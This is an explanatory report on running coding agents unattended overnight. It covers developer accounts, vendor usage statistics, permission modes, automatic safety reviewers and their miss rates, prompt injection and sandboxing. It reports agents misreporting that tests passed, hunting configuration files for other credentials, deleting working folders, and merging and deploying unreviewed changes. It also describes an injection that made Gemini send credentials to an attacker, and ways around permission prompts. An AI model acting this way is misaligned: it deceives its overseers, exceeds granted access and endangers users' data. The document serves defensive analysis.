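The largest count of completed issues comes from *Ralph Wiggum Loops*, by a developer who writes as h0bb3. Three agents with the permission bypass on worked for about nine hours on a cyberpunk role-playing game and completed 71 issues, or about one every 23 minutes for each agent. Before the run, Claude interviewed the developer about the game, which resulted in a design document of more than 50 pages. Each session took the most urgent unclaimed issue and labelled it so the other agents would leave it alone. It then wrote a failing test, made the test pass, opened a pull request, merged it, deployed the new version and exited.

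The agents ran into 25 merge conflicts, which h0bb3 gives as about 26%, implying some 96 attempts. Each time, the agent threw its work away and put the issue back in the queue. Claude Code crashed twice, and an agent's command line got stuck three times. In earlier runs, the agents kept deleting the folder they were working in until h0bb3 added instructions to leave it first.

The count of 71 needs some care because the agents also added to the list. One agent took an issue asking for an audit of the game's interface and wrote six new issues, which later sessions worked on. h0bb3 recommends this as a way to keep the backlog healthy, but it also means the agents proposed some of the night's work themselves, a more orderly form of overbaking. The post ends with h0bb3 leaving to review 71 new features that the agents had already merged and deployed, so it shows that the work was finished but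 gives little evidence of whether it was good.

Hellstrom, a solo developer whose agents delivered 11 pull requests in one night, is more critical and calls the system a proof of concept with terrible efficiency. The planned fixes, which suggest what went wrong, include a 30-minute limit for an agent stuck on one issue, a lock to prevent two agents from taking the same issue, and a full test run after each merge as well as before.

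### Routine maintenance

Holloran's post *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (1 December 2026) covers a much longer period than the other individual accounts. Holloran is a web developer, and his eight repositories include his blog, several small sites and three database-backed web applications. A Mac mini without a screen starts a Claude Code session at 1:05 a.m. and four more during the day. The session builds a queue in a fixed order: projects whose main code is failing its checks, pull requests that fail their checks, pull requests on which Holloran has commented, open issues, and ideas for improvements. It hands each task to a subagent with a fresh copy of the code.

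Before opening a pull request, a subagent must run the project's tests and then send its changes to a separate process running a stronger model. That model receives only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and the subagent keeps revising until the reviewer finds no more problems. The agents work through a GitHub account that cannot approve or merge anything, so Holloran merges every change himself. On one run in November, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. h0bb3's agents had no such restriction on merging.

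He considers the agents' notes more useful than the code. Whenever something broke in an interesting way, the agent recorded what had happened and how to avoid it. After five months there were 98 such notes, some of them correcting earlier ones. The follow-up posts he announces are about failures. Subagents reported that tests passed when GitHub's checks failed. The agent learned two rules for telling a real failure from an unreliable test, and both were false. When he made his repositories private, the agents used up a month's allowance of automated checking in 11 days. He also admits he misjudged which outside text and credentials the agents should be able to reach.

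### Machine-learning experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher who helped found OpenAI, published a small system called autoresearch. In it, a coding agent runs experiments on training a small language model, without needing a person between experiments. According to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, the system consists of three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second, about 630 lines long, holds the model and its training code, and the agent may edit all of it. The third is a text file in which the person describes the research strategy.

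VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch* describes a cycle in which the agent proposes a change, edits the code and trains the model, typically for five minutes. The agent then measures how well the model predicts text held back from training. It keeps the change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise. In one night Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments and reduced the error score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3%. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and kept roughly 20, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model to a fixed standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

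More than 97% of the changes were useless, but that did not matter because each one took a few minutes and the agent undid it automatically. Someone who tries 700 changes against the same score will also keep a few that improved it only by luck. The kept changes also helped the larger model, which the agent had not been tuning, and this partly addresses that concern.

Other people soon copied the method, with mixed results. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Shopify's head, Tobias Lütke, reported 37 experiments in one night and a 19% improvement. He used internal company data, so outsiders cannot check the figure. *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!* (Nekkalapu, 2026) describes a night of more than 40 experiments and some surprisingly creative changes to the model's design. VentureBeat reports a run on a Mac mini in which 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed.

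Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods laboratories have long used to search automatically for better model designs. They are right that the loop is not new. But AutoML systems mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary search, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write whatever code is needed to test it. He argued that agents could work this way on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Lütke has also applied the pattern to making software faster. Willison points out that this work depended on a reliable set of existing tests, and that a script for measuring speed turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can pursue.

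### What suitable tasks have in common

| Run | Automatic check | Undoing a bad result | Description of the end state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | Compiler and tests | Return to an earlier commit | Specifications that the agent could extend | Launched |
| React refactor | None reported | Close the pull request | A written coding standard | Never merged |
| Game backlog | Tests the agents wrote | Reverse a change that is already live | Criteria in each issue | Live before review |
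| Holloran's repositories | Project tests and a second model | Reject the pull request | An issue, or a failing check to repair | 33 of 36 merged in the run he reports |
| Autoresearch | Score after a few minutes' training | Automatic | A better score, with no end point | About 20 of 700 changes kept |
| Bun | Tests that existed before the port | Abandon the branch | All tests pass on six platforms | Merged and in use |

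Automatic checks matter because mistakes accumulate. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects anything, all 20 go right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent repairs those, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole sequence about 90% of the time. The check also has to be fast, because the agent runs it repeatedly. Huntley chose Rust for one version of Cursed because its compiler rejects many kinds of bad code, but compiling Rust is slow and the model needed more attempts to write correct code.

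When changes are easy to undo, a failed overnight run wastes only tokens and the time spent discovering the failure. Commits and pull requests make code changes easy to undo with almost no extra effort, but they can't undo a message the agent has sent or a customer record it has altered. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Goldman that he would let an agent scan his LinkedIn messages or track the news while he slept, but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. By this standard, h0bb3's game was riskier than Holloran's maintenance, because its agents put every change live without waiting for anyone.

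The developer also has to be able to describe the result. Cocoanetics' *My Outer Loop* (2026), a programmer's account of running two or three agent loops through the day, argues that the developer's whole advantage is knowing roughly what the answer should look like before the agent starts. Otherwise, the agent will produce plausible code and issues until the tests fail. Ports meet this requirement easily because the old program describes the result. Autoresearch can work with only a direction, improving a score, because each experiment has a time limit and the person can stop after any of them.

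Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, seems to disagree about the end state. In Goldman's article he recommends tasks that are both loosely defined and low-risk, such as having an agent read 10,000 websites overnight and bring back interesting titbits. That task has no single right answer, so no result is badly wrong. The advice makes sense for reading, but much less for code that someone will have to run.

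The React refactor had a clear end state and was easy to undo, but even a suitable task can evidently fail because it lacks a check or is too large. An agent can do six hours of good work and still leave its owner with a change too large for other people to absorb.

### Who writes these accounts

People publish the runs they find remarkable, such as a night with 71 completed issues or a spectacular accident. Ordinary nights, when an agent achieves little of note, are therefore probably missing from the record. Many of the failures described here come from Huntley and Dex, who persisted with the method and present its failures as lessons. Developers who tried it briefly and gave up are much less likely to have written about it.

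The same selection happens within a single account. Holloran gives figures for only one of about 750 runs (five a day for five months). He offers it as an example of surprising volume, so the typical run presumably opened fewer pull requests. Writers also tend to report how many commits, issues or pull requests a run produced, because those numbers are available the next morning. It takes months to find out whether anyone still uses the code, and by then few writers return to their posts.

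The tasks and the people are selected too. Developers hand over work that they expect to suit an agent, so their results are weak evidence of how agents would handle the work they kept. Huntley, Karpathy and Sumner have far more experience than most of their readers, and Sumner's employer sells the model he used. Their accounts can still be true, but readers who copy the setup may not get the same result.

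The story of the $50,000 contract has all of these weaknesses. Huntley says an engineer he had taught in San Francisco used Ralph on their next contract and got "the wildest ROI" (return on investment). The figures that circulate with the story appear in a company blog post, *Claude's Dumbest AI Is Its Smartest Weapon*, which compares $297 of API spending with a $50,000 contractor and says the result was a tested and reviewed first version. The post does not identify the client or the code. The comparison is also uneven, because $50,000 is a price charged to a client, while $297 is a single expense that leaves out the engineer's own hours.

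The details change in retelling. mejba.me puts the contract's cost at under $300, but gives about $297 as the cost of the six hackathon repositories, which actually cost about $800. According to the same page, Huntley's loop built a complete language in 30 hours, although his own essay describes a specification error that he noticed only after a month. The contract story rests on one engineer's report of their own success, passed on by the inventor of the method.

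## How common unattended runs are and how long they last

Published accounts of overnight runs can't show how common the practice is. Anthropic and OpenAI have better data because their servers handle every request, and both published usage data in 2026. Researchers have also searched public code for signs of loops. None of this work directly counts unattended runs by individuals, and the vendors' duration figures appear to leave out the scripted loops that made the practice known.

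### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) gives the most detailed figures on duration. It measures turns, which begin when Claude Code starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

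The longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models only partly explain it, and that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. One weakness of the measure is that an influx of new users can lower the percentile even if existing users don't change their habits. If the second explanation is right, people give agents longer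 stretches of work on their own projects than in their jobs.

Even the peak of about 45 minutes is far shorter than a night, but according to the captions, the data cover interactive sessions. They presumably exclude shell loops and cron jobs that call `claude -p`, since nobody types into those. Including such loops would not necessarily lengthen the turns. For example, a Ralph loop that ran for eight hours in 20-minute sessions would add 24 turns of 20 minutes each. The data should include a turn that a developer starts with one large request at 11 p.m. before going to bed, but they don't show whether anyone watched the turn.

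A later Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026, also covers only interactive use. According to the report, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this average does not show how many of those hours were unattended.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also studies the longest Claude Code turns, but counts everything between one human input and the next as a single turn. A hook that sends the agent back to work may end a turn under Anthropic's definition but not under Jellyfish's, so the two studies' turn lengths are not directly comparable.

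Anthropic's February study also covers its public API, where some work happens with nobody present. The researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share with nobody involved is probably higher than the remaining 27%, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, so a call with nobody involved could come from a ten-second job or a ten-hour run. The API also serves thousands of customers, many of them presumably companies, and only about half of the calls are for software engineering.

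### The longest reported runs

Some runs last much longer than these percentiles suggest. OpenAI, which makes Codex, says it regularly sees single runs work on one task for more than six hours, often while its staff are asleep. In a test described in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a post on its developer blog, the agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption, building a design tool from a detailed specification.

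jhneves' *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, an individual developer's account, describes a longer run. The agent reorganised an application so that its core no longer depended on its interface, without changing the product's behaviour. The developer delegated the whole job because the code already had strong tests, and had spent about a day beforehand writing the architecture documents and specifications with agents. If the 42 hours were continuous, they included at least one night. The length of a run apparently depends partly on the developer's preparation.

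### Codex at the end of the day

OpenAI has claimed that its data show overnight use of Codex. *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*, a post on a personal blog, quotes a 30 March 2026 statement in which OpenAI wrote that developers get work done "even while they sleep" and give Codex long, hard tasks, such as refactors and architecture planning, at the end of the day.

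The quoted statement has no figures. The pattern could describe a tenth of Codex users or a few hundred enthusiasts, and a task that someone starts at 6 p.m. may be finished by 6:20. The habit does not establish the blogger's claim that the agents' error rates have crossed some threshold, since people may also choose the evening because a failed run matters little to them while they are asleep.

In June 2026, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues published newer data in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, which covers Codex use by people on personal and business plans and by OpenAI's own staff. They measured how long each user's agents were active in a day, allowing gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile of OpenAI staff, the recent daily average was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the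 clock.

The paper's text gives the growth in running time for people on personal plans, but not the number of hours. Daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by about 50% during the sample period, compared with about 25% for business accounts, while the median user outside OpenAI still ran Codex only intermittently. A small group of individuals is therefore running agents for longer, but it is harder to tell whether they do so at night, because the measure adds up the time of parallel agents. Eight hours of agent time could mean one agent working overnight or four agents working for two hours in the afternoon.

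The paper has the same gap as Anthropic's study. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as batch scripts, which presumably rules out a Ralph loop running Codex. They assign each turn to the day it began, so OpenAI must know when turns start and could publish the share of individual users whose agents worked through the night. The March statement may be based on such a figure.

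The number of Codex users is also growing quickly. OpenAI counted 1.6 million in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*), and Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. But fewer than 1% of the individuals who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the latest 28-day period had used Codex, so overnight use can be spreading among Codex users and still be very rare among people who use AI. The Next Web cautions that every statistic in Johnston and colleagues' paper comes from OpenAI, which has a direct financial incentive to promote Codex. That incentive is a bigger concern for which statistics OpenAI chose to publish than for the hours, which come from server records.

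### Loops in public repositories

Lulla and colleagues looked for evidence that didn't come from vendors. They started with 36,710 GitHub repositories from a dataset they had built earlier. These were actively maintained projects in ten programming languages, and a language model had judged each to be an engineered software project. Removing 65 repositories that were no longer reachable and 158 duplicates left 36,487.

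On 19 August 2026 they searched these repositories for files that start any of eight coding tools on a schedule or in response to an event. They left out workflows that run only when a person mentions the agent, adds a label or starts them by hand. They also checked the histories of instruction and progress files for patterns that a loop might leave, such as commits at regular intervals or a coding tool making most of the commits. The searches produced 256 repositories to inspect.

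Claude Code labelled each of the 256 repositories by whether a loop had run there, and a second model tried to refute the labels. One of the researchers then checked the labels against archived run records and kept 196 repositories. The check was necessary because GitHub can mark a run as successful even if the agent never started. One repository had logged 6,290 runs of an issue-sorting workflow, but the agent had not started in any of the runs he examined.

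The researchers confirmed loops in 217 repositories, or 0.59% of the sample. They found no loop in 33 others and could not decide about six. Repository events started most of the runs in 180 of the 217, and a schedule did in 21. Another 15 used both, and one loop ran until its workflow broke. Claude Code was the main tool in 189.

Most of the event-driven loops reviewed pull requests automatically. They meet the study's definition of a loop because no person starts each run, but reviewing code when a colleague submits it is very different from working on a new program overnight. Scheduled runs are closer to the overnight practice. The 21 scheduled and 15 mixed cases total 36 repositories, about one in a thousand. The 217 also include 12 in which someone had switched off every workflow that started a loop, because the count covers any loop that had ever run.

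A search of this kind can hardly find loops on a developer's own machine. Nearly all the matched files were instructions for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running commands automatically. Those instructions must be in the repository to work. A cron entry is a setting on the developer's computer, and `/loop` exists only within an open session, so neither is pushed with the code. The resulting commits do appear in the repository and may name the agent as an author, but they look the same whether or not the developer was watching.

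Holloran's Mac mini worked on his eight repositories every night for five months, but the schedule was stored only on that machine. A search like this one might detect that an agent had written many of the commits but would probably record no loop. Lulla and colleagues found something similar in 95 of the 159 repositories where they measured the timing of reviews by GitHub's Copilot. The reviews clustered around particular authors, which suggests that those people had turned on automatic reviews in their personal accounts. The researchers did not count this as adoption by the repository.

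The researchers acknowledge that 0.59% may be too low because they didn't inspect a sample of the repositories where their searches found nothing, and they scanned only default branches. The study's selection of engineered projects may matter even more for individuals, since Osmani recalls that people first tried home-made loops mostly on personal projects. The study also found that 3,507 repositories, or 9.6%, had at least two branches whose names indicated a coding agent. Agents are much more common in these projects than committed loops, but the researchers could not tell how many of those branches came from loops.

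### Hours of running and hours of work

Several widely quoted figures about agents are in hours but do not measure how long an agent ran. The best known is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In its February study, Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly five hours for its own model Claude Opus 4.5 and compared it with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. Newer models have since surpassed the METR estimate.

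Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it called a "deployment overhang", but it conceded that the two figures are not directly comparable. A task that would take a person five hours might take an agent half an hour, and a long run might consist of many tasks that a person could finish in ten minutes each. METR's tests also have no user to interrupt the model and no real consequences if it fails. The conclusion may still be right, but it is further weakened by the missing scripted runs, in which users give agents the most autonomy.

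OpenAI's figures on requests can cause the same confusion, because they measure how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent ran. Johnston and colleagues estimated that 25.6% of individual Codex users made at least one request in May 2026 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, compared with 2.1% in December 2025. The estimates come from a language model and cover a 0.1% sample of individuals who let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the paper, advises treating them as directional.

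| Figure | What the hours measure | Whose use |
|---|---|---|
| Over 45 minutes for the longest 0.1% of turns | Time that passed during one turn | Interactive Claude Code users |
| 71 hours a day at the 99th percentile | Running time, added across parallel agents | OpenAI staff |
| Nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 | Time a skilled person would need | None, as these are test tasks |
| Eight hours or more, requested by 25.6% of users | Estimated time a person would need | Sampled individual Codex users |
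| Four to eight hours, with interventions in over half of successes | Estimated time a person would need | OpenAI's research organisation |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention by a person. This is more direct evidence than any running time of whether long tasks succeed unattended. It comes from OpenAI's staff, who have the unusual advantages of knowing the models well and having no usage limits.

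Some of the tasks in OpenAI's figure might have succeeded without help, so the figure does not mean that an unattended agent would fail more than half the time. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. OpenAI's figure also leaves out tasks that failed, with or without a person's help. Still, a developer who sees an agent complete most of its afternoon tasks with an occasional correction should expect it to complete fewer overnight, when nobody is there to correct it.

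### From usage data to individual developers

Figures about turns are also hard to convert into numbers of people. Suppose 1,000 developers each make 50 turns a day, and one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes whether the resulting 50 long turns a day are spread evenly, so that each developer has one about every 20 days, or all come from ten developers who have five a day each.

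Auto-approval settings do not show how many runs are unattended. Anthropic found that highly experienced users automatically approve every action in over 40% of their sessions, but many of them may be watching. Anthropic also expected its 2025 weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, which is slightly more informative because it suggests that very heavy use was uncommon. However, the limits could also affect busy daytime users and miss someone who ran one loop a night on a cheaper model. The estimate is also more than a year old and predates the built-in commands.

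Probably only a minority of people who use coding agents run them overnight regularly, but the evidence is too indirect to estimate the share. The vendors could supply a figure. Anthropic's suspended plan to bill `claude -p` separately from interactive use implies that it can tell the two apart, and OpenAI records when each turn begins. The most useful figure would be the share of individual accounts whose agents kept working for several hours after the last thing a person typed.

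## Permissions, credentials and isolation: what an unattended agent can reach

An agent left running overnight in an open session stops at its first permission prompt because nobody is there to answer it. This is probably why Dex needed the permission bypass to run Anthropic's Ralph plugin. In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic acknowledged that users can't start a large task and walk away under Claude Code's default settings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's approval limits often rule out long background sessions.

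In a scripted loop, a session started with `claude -p` cannot show a permission prompt, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and the agent continues without it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these sessions still start in Manual mode, even on plans where ordinary terminal sessions now start in auto mode. A Ralph loop with no permission settings could therefore run all night, rereading its specifications without being able to write any code.

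Before leaving an agent unattended, the developer has to set its permissions and isolation. Permission settings determine whether an action runs. Isolation limits what the action can do once it runs, by letting the agent reach only chosen files, credentials and networks.

### What each setting lets through

| Claude Code setting | What runs without approval | What happens to other actions overnight |
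|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | An open session waits, and a scripted one denies them |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, inside the project | The same |
| Don't ask, with an allow-list | Read-only commands and whatever the developer has approved in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project, and whatever a second model approves | Claude Code blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
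| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still need approval |

An allow-list names the commands that the agent may run without asking, such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. Combined with the "don't ask" mode, it lets a run continue without ever waiting for approval. It is hard to write a list that is long enough for a night's work and still restricts the agent. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Even `npm test` can be made to run other commands, because a file in the project defines what it does, and an agent that can edit the project can change that file.

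Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, and Anthropic points out that instructions in a prompt don't change what it allows. If a developer writes "never push to the main branch" in PROMPT.md, the agent will probably comply, but it can still push. A deny rule for that command blocks it in every mode, including bypass.

The second model in auto mode, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most actions other than reading and editing the project. It receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted text.

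By default, the classifier blocks downloading code and running it immediately, sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to production, and destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install packages that the project already lists and push to most branches of the current repository. It also lets the agent read a `.env` file, where many projects keep their passwords and keys, and send a key to the service it belongs to. Two of the defaults apply directly to overnight loops. The classifier blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. h0bb3's agents put 71 features live through such merges. The classifier also blocks an agent from starting a second agent loop that has neither human approval nor a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

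Auto mode can still stall an overnight run, because Claude Code goes back to prompting after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. Scripted runs can't prompt anyone. Claude Code used to end them at this point, according to Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Under the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent now keeps working.

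How a developer gives instructions also affects which ones the classifier can apply. If someone types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier will block a deployment, but it rereads that sentence from the conversation each time, so the block no longer applies if Claude Code's summary leaves the sentence out. A Ralph loop avoids this problem by starting fresh sessions, but the classifier never receives the contents of the plan file, so it presumably can't tell whether an unusual command came from the plan or from the agent.

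Bypass switches off both the prompts and the classifier. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated environments, and users must accept a warning the first time they run it interactively, but not when they run it from a script. The few actions that still need approval are a nuisance overnight, and Anthropic has been adjusting how they are handled. *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026), by the vendor Morph, collects the relevant changelog entries. According to these, the prompt for a dangerous deletion has waited only two minutes since 23 September before denying the command. An entry for 2 October records a fix for a bug that let such a deletion run without a prompt if the agent wrapped it in a second shell command.

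According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has a sandbox that confines the agent's writing to the project folder and turns off the network, and a separate approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. Setting that policy to "never" leaves the sandbox in place, so the run can't stall waiting for approval and its access stays limited. A Ralph loop would have trouble under this setting because the sandbox makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, which would prevent the loop from committing, and without a network it can't push or install packages. The option nicknamed `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

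Codex also has an automatic reviewer, a second agent that answers requests to leave the sandbox in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### How reliable the automatic reviewers are

Anthropic first tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and found that it blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, a night with 1,000 actions would include about four mistaken blocks, and the agent would usually need one retry after each.

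The more important test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as consent to a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. An overnight prompt that tells the agent to find the most important task and do it is even vaguer evidence of consent.

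By August, Anthropic had stronger evidence for making auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

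The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not hurt them, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product. Still, the gap is very large, and the comparison with a person matters less for an unattended run, because no person is available and the realistic alternative is bypassing every check. Anthropic describes the classifier as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise do that, and arguably a step backwards for people who review each action carefully.

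Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because people choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

OpenAI's reviewer handles fewer actions because it checks only those that need to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed to leave. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Any one of those stops ends an overnight run. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of an overeager agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it, and they don't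 expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide guarantees. The two companies used different test cases, so their figures don't show which reviewer is better.

### What an agent inherits on an ordinary laptop

An agent on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's own user account, so it starts with all of that account's permissions. It can read other projects, personal documents and the hidden folders where programs keep their settings. Those folders often hold secrets in plain text, such as SSH keys for logging in to servers and GitHub, and credentials for Amazon's cloud in `~/.aws/credentials`. Browser profiles hold saved logins, and the shell history may contain a password that someone typed into a command.

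The agent often doesn't need to find a password, because command-line tools for GitHub, cloud providers and hosting companies stay logged in between uses. It can use `git push` to update any repository the developer can, not just the one it is working on. If the developer's logins allow it, the agent can also rent servers on their cloud account or delete a production database.

An unattended agent can install packages, which are other people's code and run with the developer's permissions. With open internet access, it can also take in text and programs from strangers and send data out.

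Most jobs need very little of this access. The household spending program needs one folder, a programming language and a way to run tests. An agent building it on a laptop with the bypass on could also read the developer's tax returns and push to their employer's code. An agent can use this extra access without malice. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, trying to finish the job, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work.

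### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows the text as if its user had written it. Overnight loops often read web pages and bug reports. Osmani's daily loop, for example, collects bug reports from GitHub, where anyone can file one on a public repository.

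*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads text the attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world. The attacker can then use that text to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft.

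The outgoing channel is the hardest of the three to recognise. An agent doesn't need an upload command, because it can request a web page whose address contains the stolen text, or put the text in a commit to a public repository. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes one such attack, which the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity. The researchers hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a software integration guide. Google's Gemini model read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's project, and used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

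The three conditions describe data theft. A hostile instruction can make an agent delete files without access to private data or an outgoing channel, and an agent can do damage by mistake with no attacker involved. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) also lists destructive commands and attackers using the developer's machine to attack someone else among the risks of running agents unattended without approvals.

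Models have become harder to hijack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its own and OpenAI's coding agents with 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the same models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models and not from auto mode's classifier. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

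Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model. Repeating a scenario ten times gives little information about untried scenarios. No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but that is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% on new ones (3 ÷ 72, a standard rule of thumb). An attacker who can file bug reports can also keep trying different wordings without the developer running an unattended agent noticing the failed attempts.

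### Ways to isolate the agent

| Method | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Other agents' unfinished work | The whole computer, and the project's Git history |
| Claude Code's Bash sandbox | Files outside the project, from changes by shell commands | By default, reading nearly the whole disk |
| Container | Folders on the computer that the developer hasn't shared with it | Shared folders, and any credentials inside |
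| Virtual machine | The same, behind a stronger wall | The same |
| Spare computer | The main computer's files | Everything on the spare, including its logins |
| Hosted sandbox | All of the developer's own machines | The repository, and any secrets the developer adds |

A Git worktree is an extra working copy of a project that shares the original's history. Macedo (2026) writes in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* that worktrees let parallel agents run without colliding, the problem Sumner hit when his agents undid one another's changes. A worktree does not restrict what the agent can reach, and it can widen access slightly. When an agent in Claude Code's sandbox works in one, the sandbox also lets it write to most of the main project's `.git` folder.

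The Bash sandbox is the easiest real restriction to add, since it comes with Claude Code. The operating system enforces it, so it applies regardless of the model's behavior. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, shell commands can then write only inside the project and need approval for each new internet domain. The defaults are less suited to unattended runs than to supervised ones. Commands can still read `~/.ssh` and the Amazon credentials file unless the developer blocks those folders. A request to an unapproved domain triggers a prompt, which nobody will answer overnight. If a required component is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless the developer has set it to refuse.

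The Bash sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers (programs that connect it to outside services) run directly on the computer. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore rules out using the Bash sandbox alone for fully unattended runs. It suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a separate tool that is still in beta.

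A container is an isolated environment that has its own files but shares the operating system's core with the computer it runs on. The agent inside sees only the folders that the developer connects to it. Anthropic publishes an example whose firewall blocks all but approved internet addresses. A container doesn't protect anything the developer puts in it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside one, a malicious project can steal whatever is there, including the Codex login, and recommends this setup only for repositories the developer trusts.

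A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is harder to break out of than a container. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox that runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine. Keys for AI services stay outside, and a proxy on the developer's computer adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a key without seeing it. By default, the sandbox forwards the developer's SSH agent, so a process inside can't copy the private key but can still use it to log in. The coding agent can also read any `.env` file in the project, even in a stricter mode where it works on its own copy of the code.

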